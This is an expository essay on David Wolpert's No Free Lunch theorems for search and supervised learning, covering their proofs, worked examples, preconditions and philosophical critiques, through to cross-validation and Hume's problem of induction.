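# David Wolpert on what the No Free Lunch theorems do and do not imply

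## What the theorems prove

The No Free Lunch (NFL) theorems concern algorithms that search for a good answer among many candidates and algorithms that learn from examples. They show that all such algorithms perform equally well on points they have not yet seen when performance is averaged over every possible problem, with each problem weighted equally. David Wolpert, who proved the earliest of them, is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. According to *David H. Wolpert*, a profile from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, he earned his degrees in physics, worked at IBM and NASA's Ames Research Center, and devised stacking, a technique for combining several learning algorithms.

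In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) report that some computer scientists rank the theorems among the most important results about learning from data, while some philosophers see them as a more radical form of David Hume's doubt that past experience supports any prediction. Wolpert thinks much of the research on the theorems has missed their main implications.

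The first results were about learning. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert proved that pure reasoning cannot justify the step from reproducing a set of examples to predicting well outside it. Early versions of the theorems followed in 1992, and the full statement appeared in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). Wolpert credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist D. Haussler. Wolpert and Macready (1997) extended the result to search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. That paper alone had more than 2,500 citations by spring 2012, and Wolpert (2012) wrote a short Santa Fe note, *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean*, to correct what he saw as the usual reading. He later expanded the note into *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), adding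 a discussion of proofs that seem to favour particular algorithms. The longer piece appeared in 2021 as a chapter of a Springer volume edited by Pardalos, Rasskazova and Vrahatis.

### The inner product formula

A search problem is a function $f$ from a set $X$ of inputs to a set $Y$ of numerical outputs. For example, the inputs might be a machine's settings, and the outputs the cost of running it at each setting. The searcher can evaluate $f$ at any input but has no formula for it. A search algorithm is a rule that picks an untried input at each step, given the inputs and outputs seen so far. After $m$ tries, a performance measure $\Phi$ turns the list of $m$ outputs into a score, such as the lowest cost found.

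People are usually uncertain which problem an algorithm will face, and a prior over problems, $P(f)$, expresses this uncertainty by assigning each possible problem a probability. Wolpert points out that people often act on such a prior even when they know the problem $f$ exactly. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Someone with a particular list will often run the same algorithm they would run on any other list, as if they knew only that they had a travelling salesman problem.

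How likely is an algorithm $A$ to achieve a given score $\phi$ after $m$ tries? The score depends only on the list of outputs, $d_Y$, so one adds up the probabilities of all the lists that produce it:

$$P(\phi \mid A, m) = \sum_{d_Y} P(d_Y \mid A, m)\,\delta(\phi, \Phi(d_Y))$$

Here $\delta$ equals 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The probability of a list is in turn an average over problems:

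$$P(d_Y \mid A, m) = \sum_f P(d_Y \mid f, A, m)\,P(f)$$

The last factor is plain $P(f)$, with no mention of $A$, because choosing an algorithm does not change which problem one faces. Putting the second line into the first and summing over lists before problems gives

$$P(\phi \mid A, m) = \sum_f P(f)\,D_A(f)$$

where $D_A(f)$ is the probability that $A$ scores $\phi$ on problem $f$ in $m$ tries. This is the inner product formula. It takes two lists of numbers, each with one entry per problem, multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. All the details of how the algorithm works are in $D_A$, and all the details of the world are in $P(f)$.

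Wolpert calls an algorithm "aligned" with $P(f)$ when this product is large for good scores, that is, when the algorithm does well on the problems that are likely to come up. The term is geometrical (two vectors pointing in similar directions) and is unrelated to alignment in AI safety. On this account, the many person-years of work on the travelling salesman problem have presumably produced algorithms aligned with the kinds of city lists that interest researchers, even though nobody has written down the prior over those lists.

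### The search theorem

Three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with output 0 or 1, make eight possible problems. The searcher has two tries to find a 1. The table compares trying $a$ then $b$ with trying $c$ then $b$. An entry of 1 marks a success, so the last two columns are the $D_A$ in the formula.

| Outputs at (a, b, c) | a then b | c then b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
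| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

If all eight problems are equally likely, both orders succeed with probability 6/8. If only (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) can occur, with equal chance, trying $a$ then $b$ succeeds half the time, while trying $c$ then $b$ always succeeds because $c$ has a 1 in both problems. If only (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) can occur, again with equal chance, the results swap.

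No cleverer rule would change the total of six. Whichever input comes first, four of the eight problems have a 0 there and four have a 1. Whatever turns up, the four problems that remain split evenly again at the next input, whichever it is. So each of the four possible pairs of outputs comes from exactly two problems, and only the pair (0, 0) is a failure. In general each list of $m$ outputs comes from exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ problems, where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs, however the algorithm chose where to look. Wolpert and Macready prove this by induction on $m$. Since the score depends only on the list, it follows that

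$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, A) \text{ is the same for every search algorithm } A.$$

This is the NFL theorem for search. It also covers algorithms that make random choices, including the one that picks every new input at random, and it holds for any performance measure computed from the outputs.

Wolpert prefers to state the theorem as a trade-off. For any set $B$ of problems, an algorithm's total performance on $B$ equals a constant minus its total performance on all other problems, and the constant is the same for every algorithm. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must therefore lose to it on the others by the same total amount. In his example of a search for low values, hill descending, which moves towards lower outputs, loses to hill ascending on "as many" problems as it wins. The quotation marks are needed because the theorem equates total performance, not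 the number of problems won, so many narrow wins can balance a few heavy losses.

The theorem also makes some hard-looking calculations easy. An average over all problems is the same for every algorithm, so one can find it for a complicated evolutionary algorithm by working it out for the simplest one. Wolpert and Macready use this to derive a benchmark. If costs run from 0 to 1 in very fine steps, the lowest cost found after $m$ distinct tries, averaged over all problems, is $1/(m+1)$ for every algorithm, or one tenth after nine tries. If an algorithm's best cost falls no faster than that on a real problem, it is doing no better than one would expect on a problem drawn at random, and its user has little reason to say that it is well matched to the problem.

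### The learning theorem

In supervised learning the aim is to guess the whole function. The algorithm receives a training set $d$ of $m$ inputs with their outputs and returns a hypothesis $h$, its guess at the target function $f$. Off-training-set error is the error of that guess on inputs outside the training set. With a loss function $L$ that scores each wrong output, and weights $\pi(q)$ for how much each input $q$ counts, it is

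$$C(f,h,d) = \frac{\sum_{q \notin d} \pi(q)\,L(f(q),h(q))}{\sum_{q \notin d} \pi(q)}$$

An inner product formula holds here too. When targets and hypotheses are ordinary single-valued functions, the probability of an error of size $c$ is

$$P(c \mid d) = \sum_{f,h} P(h \mid d)\,P(f \mid d)\,M_{c,d}(f,h)$$

where $M_{c,d}(f,h)$ is 1 if hypothesis $h$ has error $c$ on target $f$, and 0 otherwise. The term $P(h \mid d)$ is the learning algorithm, and $P(f \mid d)$ is the prior over problems after one has updated it on the training set. How well an algorithm generalises depends on how these two match.

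In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) gives the learning theorem in two forms. First, for training sets of size $m$, the probability of any given off-training-set error, summed over all targets, is the same for every learning algorithm. Second, if the distribution $P(f)$ over targets is uniform, the probability of any given error is the same for every algorithm even for a fixed training set. Both forms hold only under conditions on the loss function and on how the training data arise.

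Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 256 possible labelings. Suppose the learner has tasted six kinds. Four labelings fit everything it has seen, one for each way of labeling the remaining two kinds. If it guesses "not tasty" for one and "tasty" for the other, its error (the share of those two guesses that are wrong) is 0 under one labeling, 1/2 under two, and 1 under the fourth. Any other pair of guesses gives the same tally, so the average error is always 1/2. The first six labels don't change this average, because the four labelings are equally weighted whatever pattern those six form.

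Feedback between predictions does not help either. In another of their examples, the learner predicts each morning for three days whether breakfast will be tasty, and sees each answer before predicting again. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories and three errors in one history. Cross-validation, the standard way of choosing among algorithms by how well they predict held-out data, is itself a learning algorithm once the candidates are fixed, so the learning theorem applies to it too.

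### Conditions to check before citing the theorems

The proofs work by counting problems, so they require finite sets of inputs and outputs. The main text of Wolpert's chapter allows countable sets, which may be infinite, but its appendix assumes finite ones. Wolpert and Macready regard the restriction to finite sets as harmless, since a digital computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits.

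Their rule about repeated tries matters more in practice. They count only distinct evaluations, but many real algorithms keep no record of the inputs they have tried and return to some of them. In the three-input example, an algorithm that tries $a$ twice finds a 1 in only four of the eight problems, so it does worse than its rivals if repeats count as tries. The theorem does not cover running time, because running time is not a function of the outputs found. It also does not cover methods such as branch and bound, which discard whole groups of candidates by examining the cost of partly built solutions. Arguing that one algorithm is faster than another, or that it uses the inner structure of a problem, therefore does not conflict with the theorem.

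The theorems for learning require off-training-set error, which is measured only on inputs the learner has not seen. Most of learning theory counts error over all inputs, including those in the training set, so a learner can lower its error just by memorising. If all eight kinds of oatmeal count equally, a learner that recalls its six labels and guesses the other two has an average error of 1/8 over all labelings, against 1/2 for one that always answers "tasty". Wolpert calls off-training-set error a tool for separating recall from generalisation, and considers it neither the right nor the wrong measure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that it is clearly the better measure when labels are noisy, since a learner then still has something to estimate about inputs it has seen. The theorems also require that the outputs in the training set not depend on the target's values at inputs outside it.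 Otherwise the examples would give information about the unseen points.

The loss function has to be homogeneous, meaning that every guess gives the same collection of losses across all the possible true outputs. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is homogeneous. With three possible outputs, for example, every guess gives one loss of 0 and two losses of 1.

The No Free Lunch result for equally weighted problems does not hold for squared error. Suppose the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2. Guessing 1 gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3. Guessing 0 gives 0, 1 and 4, which average 5/3, and guessing 2 gives the same average. An algorithm that always guesses 1 therefore beats one that always guesses 0, even with all problems weighted equally. Wolpert discusses such free lunches in *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*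 (1996). The advantage is limited, though, because it comes from guessing near the middle of the range rather than from learning from the data. Under equal weighting, the best possible algorithm here ignores its training set and always guesses 1. Wolpert (1995) makes a similar point in general terms, showing that algorithms do differ under quadratic loss, but each is still equivalent on average to a "randomized" version of itself.

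Whether anyone has reason to weight all problems equally is separate from the proof, which does not always need equal weighting. For search, Wolpert and Macready show that the result holds under any prior that draws each output independently from the same distribution. If each output in the three-input example is 1 with probability 0.1, any two distinct tries succeed with probability 0.19. The learning theorem fails under this prior, because a learner that always guesses 0 is wrong only a tenth of the time. A sharpened version of the search theorem gives an exact condition for sets of equally likely problems. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint, who credit it to an earlier paper, restate it in a 2003 abstract reproduced on Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems*. Search algorithms perform equally over such a set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling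 the outputs of any problem in the set among the inputs always gives a problem in the set. The three problems with exactly one 1 form a closed set, and both orders in the table succeed on two of them. The pair (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is not closed under permutation, which is why one order could do better there. Igel and Toussaint extend the condition to priors that weight problems unequally, and add that the sets people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

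Wolpert also proves a version that averages over priors instead of problems. When the average is uniform over every possible prior $P(f)$, each problem has the same average probability by symmetry, so the search theorem applies again. If an algorithm does better than another under some set of priors, it must do correspondingly worse, on average, under the rest.

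## Finding the assumption in an argument about algorithms

Unless one algorithm does at least as well as another on every problem, a claim about which is better depends on how likely each problem is. The inner product formula makes this dependence explicit. One can therefore check an argument by asking which prior over problems would make its conclusion true, and what reason there is to believe in that prior. People who argue about algorithms often leave the prior unstated, and some don't notice that they need one.

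### "All algorithms are equally good in practice"

This conclusion requires a uniform prior, or one of the few others under which all algorithms perform equally well. Wolpert does not think such a prior describes the real world. In a 1996 passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he says he is not claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice, and he gives non-uniformity as the reason some tend to do better than others in the real world. In his later chapter, he calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving results about non-uniform ones and says that nobody should read the theorems as an endorsement of it. Someone who believes that $P(f)$ is uniform must conclude that all algorithms perform equally well, but that conclusion is justified only if the belief is.

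The belief has strange consequences. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for a thousand years. Under a uniform assumption about its possible colours, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

*Two Broad Classes of Functions* (Streeter, 2003) gives an exact test for search. All search algorithms perform equally under a prior if and only if, whatever the outputs so far, every untried input has the same chance of producing any given output. Suppose a searcher has sampled 1,000 inputs from each of two groups, and the outputs average 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The searcher then bets on which group's next sample will be higher. If Streeter's condition holds, the bet is even and the difference so far was an extraordinary coincidence. Anyone who thinks the first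 group is the better bet has rejected the assumption that makes all search algorithms equal.

### "Real problems are not uniformly distributed, so the theorems do not matter"

Wolpert accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but replies that this alone doesn't determine which algorithm to use. In the three-input example above, the two priors that allowed only a pair of problems were both non-uniform, yet they favoured opposite orders.

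Some non-uniform priors favour neither order. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) reviews proofs that search algorithms perform equally well on average whenever problems that are shuffles of one another are equally probable. For example, if (0, 0, 0) has probability 0.1 and each of the three problems with exactly one 1 has probability 0.3, both orders succeed with probability 0.6.

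Igel and Toussaint pointed out that a prior picked at random from all possible priors has zero probability of meeting this condition. McDermott doesn't think this removes the difficulty, because the distribution of real problems isn't a random pick from all distributions. He prefers to say what is special about real problems. A few problems have structure that gives an algorithm the right hints, a few have structure that misleads it, and the great majority have effectively no structure. A researcher can assume that nobody wants to solve the misleading ones. This assumption is a definite claim about $P(f)$, so it can support a choice of algorithm.

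Wolpert's other reply is his theorem about averages over priors, by which whatever an algorithm gains on a rival under some priors it loses under the others. To derive it, let $\pi$ be a prior that gives problem $f$ the probability $\pi(f)$, and write $E_A(f)$ for algorithm $A$'s expected performance on $f$ after $m$ tries. Its expected performance under $\pi$ is then $\sum_f \pi(f)E_A(f)$. Now average this uniformly over the set $\Omega$ of all possible priors:

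$$\int_\Omega d\pi \sum_f \pi(f)\,E_A(f) \;=\; \sum_f E_A(f)\int_\Omega d\pi\,\pi(f) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_f E_A(f)$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, and $d\pi$ is scaled so that the whole set of priors has weight 1. The first step only changes the order of summation. The second uses symmetry. Every problem has the same average probability, $1/N$, because swapping the names of two problems leaves the set of all priors unchanged. The result is the plain average over problems, which is the same for every algorithm by the search theorem.

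In 1996 Wolpert concluded from this kind of result that uniform distributions are "the average case" and not a pathological one. He also put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a particular algorithm to show that the true prior is one that favours it.

In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) had already criticized the equal weighting. They argue that an average over all targets, without regard to their probability, matters only in a uniformly random universe, where learning is impossible. In other universes, good and bad performance cancel out only if certain symmetries hold, and they see no a priori reason to believe in those symmetries.

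Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that even the critics have conceded too much. Rao, Gordon and Spears conjectured that our world has strong regularities, which invites the question of how they know. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert is the one who must justify his assumption, since he needs the uniform distribution to get from his theorem to the claim that algorithms are equivalent. Averaging over priors doesn't justify it, because a critic can ask why all priors should count equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also ask what the probability of a learning situation is supposed to be. If it is a degree of belief, philosophers and statisticians have long since abandoned the idea that ignorance calls for a uniform one. If it is a physical chance, as some of Wolpert's remarks suggest, he has not explained what sort.

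The philosopher Gerhard Schurz makes the objection about levels with a short calculation in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023). He takes an event that can be 0 or 1, writes $p$ for the probability of a 1, and treats all values of $p$ as equally likely. The expected probability of a 1 is then $\int_0^1 p\,dp = 1/2$, the same as under a uniform prior over the two outcomes. An average over priors is therefore a uniform prior one level up. Wolpert's own derivation confirms this, since the $1/N$ in its last line is the uniform prior.

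The choice of priors to average over also matters. For two such events in a row, averaging uniformly over every prior on the four sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 gives each sequence a probability of 1/4. The first event then gives no information about the second, which rules out learning. If one instead averages uniformly over only the priors in which the two events are independent and share the same $p$, the four probabilities are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A 1 is then followed by another 1 two times out of three, so learning is possible.

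Wolpert answers that the theorems involve no belief about the world. In his reply to an earlier book by Schurz, he denies that they assume a uniform prior governs the universe or best expresses ignorance, and he calls it a "category error" to read any such assumption into them. This seems right as a description of the mathematics, since the gains and losses balance whatever anyone believes. But the balance is a reason to regard two algorithms as equally good choices only if one also assumes that the priors on each side are equally credible, and Schurz's objection applies to that assumption. Wolpert's theorem does support the narrower point that anyone who appeals to non-uniformity has to say which non-uniformity they mean.

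Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a weaker statement that doesn't assume all targets are equally likely. For every data-only learning algorithm, one that takes only data as input, there is a situation where it does badly and another data-only algorithm does well. With two possible labels, a learner's off-training-set error averages 1/2 over all targets, so its error must be at least 1/2 on some target. An algorithm that ignores its data and always guesses that target makes no errors there. The proof uses the average only to show that there is a target on which the learner does badly.

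Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind without putting any distribution on the possible situations. In his simplest case, a predictor sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on. Each sequence on which it succeeds is fixed by a finite opening and the predictor's guesses after that. There are only countably many finite openings, so the predictor succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. But any predictor can be improved. A new predictor can bet on one sequence where the old one fails until the data depart from it, then copy the old predictor from then on. It succeeds wherever the old one did and on one more sequence. In this setting there is no best predictor, but some are strictly better than others, which would be impossible if they all had equal averages.

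### "This error bound holds whatever the target is"

Learning theory contains many proofs that, for every possible $f$, an algorithm's error will probably stay within some margin. Wolpert sees two problems with using these proofs to justify preferring an algorithm without assuming a prior. Many of them concern error over all inputs, not off-training-set error. They also hold $f$ fixed and average over possible training sets, whereas a person choosing an algorithm has one training set and doesn't know $f$. He calls this "backwards", and notes that it is a central issue in the old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians.

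Here $C'$ is error over all inputs and $C$ is off-training-set error. The bounds concern $\mathbb{E}(C' \mid f, m)$, but the user wants $\mathbb{E}(C \mid d)$. Wolpert claims that the rules of probability can't be used to derive a ranking of algorithms by the second quantity from a ranking by the first without an assumption about $P(f)$, however large the set of inputs is.

Suppose a hypothesis $h$, fixed in advance, labels every member of a very large set of inputs 0 or 1, and it makes no errors on 20 distinct inputs drawn at random. If its true error is $e$, the chance of a perfect score is about $(1-e)^{20}$, which is about 1.2% when $e$ is 0.2 and about one in a million when $e$ is 1/2. So for each target function $f$, a large gap between sample error and true error is improbable, but this alone does not show that $h$ is probably a good hypothesis.

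That conclusion is wrong under a uniform $P(f)$. Every label is an independent fair coin toss, so a perfect score is luck and has probability $1/2^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. Even after a perfect score, the labels of the untested inputs are still fair coin tosses, and the expected error on them is still 1/2. This doesn't contradict the bound, which limits how often a bad hypothesis gets a perfect score but not what fraction of perfect scores belong to bad hypotheses. Under a uniform prior nearly all perfect scores do, because almost every $f$ on a large set disagrees with $h$ on about half of the inputs.

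Making the prior very slightly non-uniform changes the answer. Each of the last three priors below puts a little extra weight on one target and spreads the rest evenly.

| Prior over targets | Expected error on untested inputs after 20 correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 that $h$ is exactly right | 0.24 |
| 1 in 1,000 that $h$ is exactly right | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 that the target agrees with $h$ on those 20 inputs and nowhere else | 0.76 |

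The prior in the bottom row has to single out in advance the same 20 inputs that the tester later draws at random. Most people would find that unbelievable, with good reason, but their reason is a judgement about $P(f)$, and the error bound does not include that judgement.

Wolpert's general point about a fixed hypothesis like this one is that, averaged over all priors, expected off-training-set error does not depend on sample error, even when the training set is large and the set of inputs much larger. In his 1996 paper, he applies the same reasoning to learners that choose their hypothesis from the data. He writes that one cannot infer that off-training-set error is probably small from a low error rate, a large training set and a small Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how rich a learner's range of hypotheses is).

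Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the choice between the two kinds of error often makes no practical difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, the two errors differ on average by less than about one in a million. Something else must explain how the bounds and the theorems can both be true.

Their explanation compares empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a fixed set $\mathcal{F}$ of hypotheses the one with the fewest errors on the training data, with the opposite method, which picks the one with the most. Given $n$ examples, the expected error of empirical risk minimisation is at most $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{F}|/(2n)}$ above that of the best hypothesis in $\mathcal{F}$. The expected error of the opposite method is at most the same amount below that of the worst. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this margin is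 about 0.019. Under the uniform prior, however, both methods have an expected off-training-set error of 1/2. When off-training-set error is nearly equal to overall error, this is possible only if the best hypothesis has an expected error of at least about 0.48 and the worst at most about 0.52, so no hypothesis in $\mathcal{F}$ does much better than random guessing.

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains a good hypothesis, the bound guarantees that empirical risk minimisation will come close to it given enough data. So when somebody cites such a bound in favour of an algorithm, one should look for their reason to think that $\mathcal{F}$ contains a good hypothesis.

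### "Simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true"

This principle is known as Occam's razor, and some Bayesian statisticians argue that it follows from probability theory. They treat a model as a family of possible functions and compare models by how probable each makes the data. A flexible model has to spread its probability over many possible data sets, so it assigns less to the one observed.

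Suppose that all 20 training labels are 1. A simple model contains two functions, "always 0" and "always 1", and a flexible model contains every function. Within each model, all functions are equally likely. The data have probability 1/2 under the simple model and 1/1,048,576 under the flexible one, a ratio of 524,288 to 1. Someone who began with even odds on the two models will now be almost certain that every remaining label is 1.

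Wolpert replies that such arguments rest on an unstated prior over problems. In this example, giving the models even odds put half of the total probability on just two functions before any data came in. If the small model instead contains a function that labels the 20 training inputs 1 and all others 0, together with its reverse, the factor is again 524,288, but every remaining label is now almost certainly 0. Wolpert points out that redefining the models in this way can make any algorithm come out better than any other.

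A defender of the razor might answer that the second model isn't really simple, because describing it means picking out 20 inputs. Lattimore and Hutter make this precise by measuring the complexity of a labeling by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million 1s, but the results of a million coin tosses would probably need a program of about a million bits. They use a prior devised by Ray Solomonoff, in which each program of length $\ell$ contributes a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ to the labeling it produces, so labelings with short programs get most of the probability.

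Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm has an expected off-training-set error below 1/2 under this prior. The algorithm predicts 1 whenever all the training labels are 1. As the number of inputs grows, the function that is 1 everywhere keeps at least a fixed share of the prior, while the share of any function that breaks the pattern at the last few inputs shrinks towards zero. They call the result "extremely weak". It applies when the number of inputs is very large and all but a fixed number of them are in the training set, and the advantage over guessing may be small.

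A preference for simplicity is also not enough if the training data are badly chosen. In another of their examples, the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably choose "always 0" as the simplest fit and then mislabel the other eight. Choosing the training inputs at random would very likely have avoided this.

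Streeter gives some evidence that practical problems have short programs. If a search problem has inputs of 500 bytes and outputs of 4 bytes, a full table of its outputs would take $2^{4005}$ bits. Programs for real problems of that size run on ordinary computers and take up perhaps tens of megabytes. There are too few short programs to produce every shuffle of the outputs of a function with many different outputs. Streeter uses this to show that sets of functions with suitably bounded program length are not closed under permutation, so the search theorem fails for them. This shows that some search algorithms outperform others on such sets, but not which ones.

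*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a larger claim for the short-program prior. It calls the assumption behind the No Free Lunch theorems "misguided" and presents Solomonoff's method as a general way to learn that requires only that the environment have some structure, of any type. Wolpert's reply to Lattimore and Hutter applies here too. He says that they assume one particular prior and then show that algorithms differ under it, which is consistent with the theorems.

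The prior also depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes program lengths by at most a constant. This hardly matters for very long descriptions, but Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that it can matter a good deal for small problems. In a language with a built-in command for "these 20 inputs", the perverse model above would count as simple.

Wolpert does not reject Occam's razor. He cites his own 1990 result, which derives one form of the razor from the assumption that an algorithm does better, on average, as it receives more data. That assumption is also a claim about which problems are likely. Few people would dispute it, but it is false under a uniform prior.

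## Cross-validation, science and Hume's problem of induction

David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic alone can't justify this, because the next case could break the pattern without contradiction. The past success of such inferences can't either, because expecting that success to continue is another inference of the same kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the No Free Lunch theorems as versions of the first half of this argument, because the theorems limit what anyone can prove about a learning algorithm before seeing how the world behaves.

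In the No Free Lunch theorems, as Wolpert sets them out, the function $f$ stays the same throughout, and the only difficulty is that some inputs remain untried. The theorems therefore apply even if nature never changes, whereas people often picture Hume's problem as a worry that it might, so that the sun fails to rise tomorrow. A chemist may be certain that the laws of chemistry are fixed and still not know what a compound does at a temperature nobody has tested. Hume's argument shows only that a pattern may fail. The theorems add that, when all possible functions are weighted equally, any method's failures exactly offset its successes.

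### Two scientists with the same data

Wolpert's main example has two scientists who share a fixed set of favourite learning algorithms. Scientist A uses cross-validation. She trains each algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and picks the one with the lowest error. She then trains that algorithm on all the data and uses it to predict. Scientist B uses anti-cross-validation, which differs only in picking the algorithm with the highest error. With the candidates fixed, both procedures are themselves learning algorithms, so by the No Free Lunch theorem for learning, B predicts unseen points as well as A on average when all functions are weighted equally.

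Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to produce functions on which B wins, but it is easy in a very small case. With four inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, a function can be written as its four labels in order. The scientists have seen the first three labels and must predict the fourth. They have two candidate rules, which Wolpert uses in a similar argument. One predicts the more common label in the training data, and the other predicts the less common one.

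Suppose the first three labels are all 0. Cross-validation hides each label in turn, and each rule predicts it from the other two. The majority rule is right every time and the minority rule is always wrong. A therefore uses the majority rule and predicts 0 for the fourth input, while B uses the minority rule and predicts 1.

| Function | Labels seen | A (cross-validation) predicts | B (anti-cross-validation) predicts | Who is right |
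|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 000 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1111 | 111 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0001 | 000 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 1110 | 111 | 1 | 0 | B |

Cross-validation is always right about the fourth input if only 0000 and 1111 can occur, and always wrong if only 0001 and 1110 can occur. In both cases, the data look the same and the majority rule gets a perfect cross-validation score.

The result doesn't depend on having the odd label in last place. Suppose the scientists see 0, 0 and 1, and count a tie as half an error. Hiding the 1 leaves two 0s, and the minority rule correctly predicts 1. Hiding either 0 leaves a tie. Cross-validation now favours the minority rule, which predicts 1 for the remaining input. Across all 16 functions, cross-validation is right on the two constant functions and the six with two labels of each kind, and wrong on the eight with a single odd label, whichever input is unseen.

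Still, few scientists would choose anti-cross-validation. Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which people choose among theories by how well they predict the results of later experiments. By the inner product formula, a preference for this procedure must correspond to a bias towards some $P(f)$. Nobody has written this bias down as a prior, and scientists don't argue about it as they do about most other biases, such as a preference for smooth functions or for hypotheses with few adjustable parameters. Yet it is the justification for judging algorithms by contests with hidden test data.

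Part of the difficulty is that the prior has to suit the candidate algorithms. If the two rules in the four-input case are replaced with "always 0" and "always 1", then after seeing 0, 0 and 1, cross-validation picks "always 0" and predicts 0, whereas with the original rules it predicted 1. The functions that favour cross-validation therefore change with the algorithms it chooses among, so no single prior could justify it for every set of candidates.

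Wolpert extends the argument to science as a whole. In his version, each input is a way of setting up an experiment, each output is the result, $f$ represents the laws of physics, and a learning algorithm represents a scientist who turns data into theories. If one scientist produces more accurate theories than another in some set of universes, the other does better in the remaining universes by the same total amount. This holds even when the universes have produced identical data so far, as 0000 and 0001 do. In that case, the scientists cannot tell from past experiments which kind of universe they are in.

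A good track record doesn't show that a method will keep working, either. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each choose a search algorithm for every problem they meet. One observer predicts that whoever has won most often will keep winning, and another predicts that the other professor will win next. These are the majority and minority rules again. If 1 marks a problem on which Smith wins, 1110 is a world in which Smith wins three times and then loses. If Smith uses cross-validation and Jones uses anti-cross-validation, relying on Smith's record means using cross-validation to justify itself, which is the circular step that Hume identified.

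### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is misleading to conclude that cross-validation is no more justified than anti-cross-validation. The theorems concern data-only algorithms, whereas cross-validation also needs the user to supply a set of candidates. They call it "model-dependent", where a model is an explicit statement of the user's assumptions, such as a set of hypotheses or a set of algorithms that each use different hypotheses. One can then ask whether cross-validation makes good use of whatever model it is given.

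They prove that it does for a simplified version, which trains $m$ algorithms on the first half of $n$ examples and picks the one with the fewest errors on the second half. If $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the expected error of algorithm $k$ after training on the first half, the expected error of the procedure satisfies

$$\mathcal{E} \le \min_k \mathcal{E}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

With ten algorithms and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.015. By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation comes equally close to the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say they cannot imagine a condition under which anyone could prove an interesting guarantee in its favour.

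The four-input case doesn't contradict this bound. With two rules and three examples, the last term is 0.48, so the bound rules out very little. The bound also assumes that the examples and the test cases are independent draws from one distribution, and it counts error over all inputs, which matters a lot when there are only four.

This reply belongs to a wider view of induction. Hume supposed that all inductive reasoning relies on one principle, that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who objected that every inductive inference may need some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A doctor and an astronomer, for example, can each rely on what they know of their own subject. On this view, we don't need to find a general fact about the universe that makes cross-validation work.

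One of the paper's reviewers objected that methods like these are still biased, because they assume that the evidence so far is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, but reply that this bias is already part of the assumption that the data are drawn independently from one distribution. Given that assumption, trusting the evidence is provably the better policy.

The model and the assumption about sampling both remain unjustified. If every candidate is poor, cross-validation will select a poor one. If the cases that matter differ systematically from the examples, the bound does not apply to them. Defending either assumption requires further evidence, which can't be interpreted without more assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and conclude that the question of ultimate justification leads back to Hume's original problem, which the theorems do not make any deeper. They also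 admit that method and model are harder to separate in deep learning, where the networks can represent almost any function and much of the useful bias seems to come from the training procedure.

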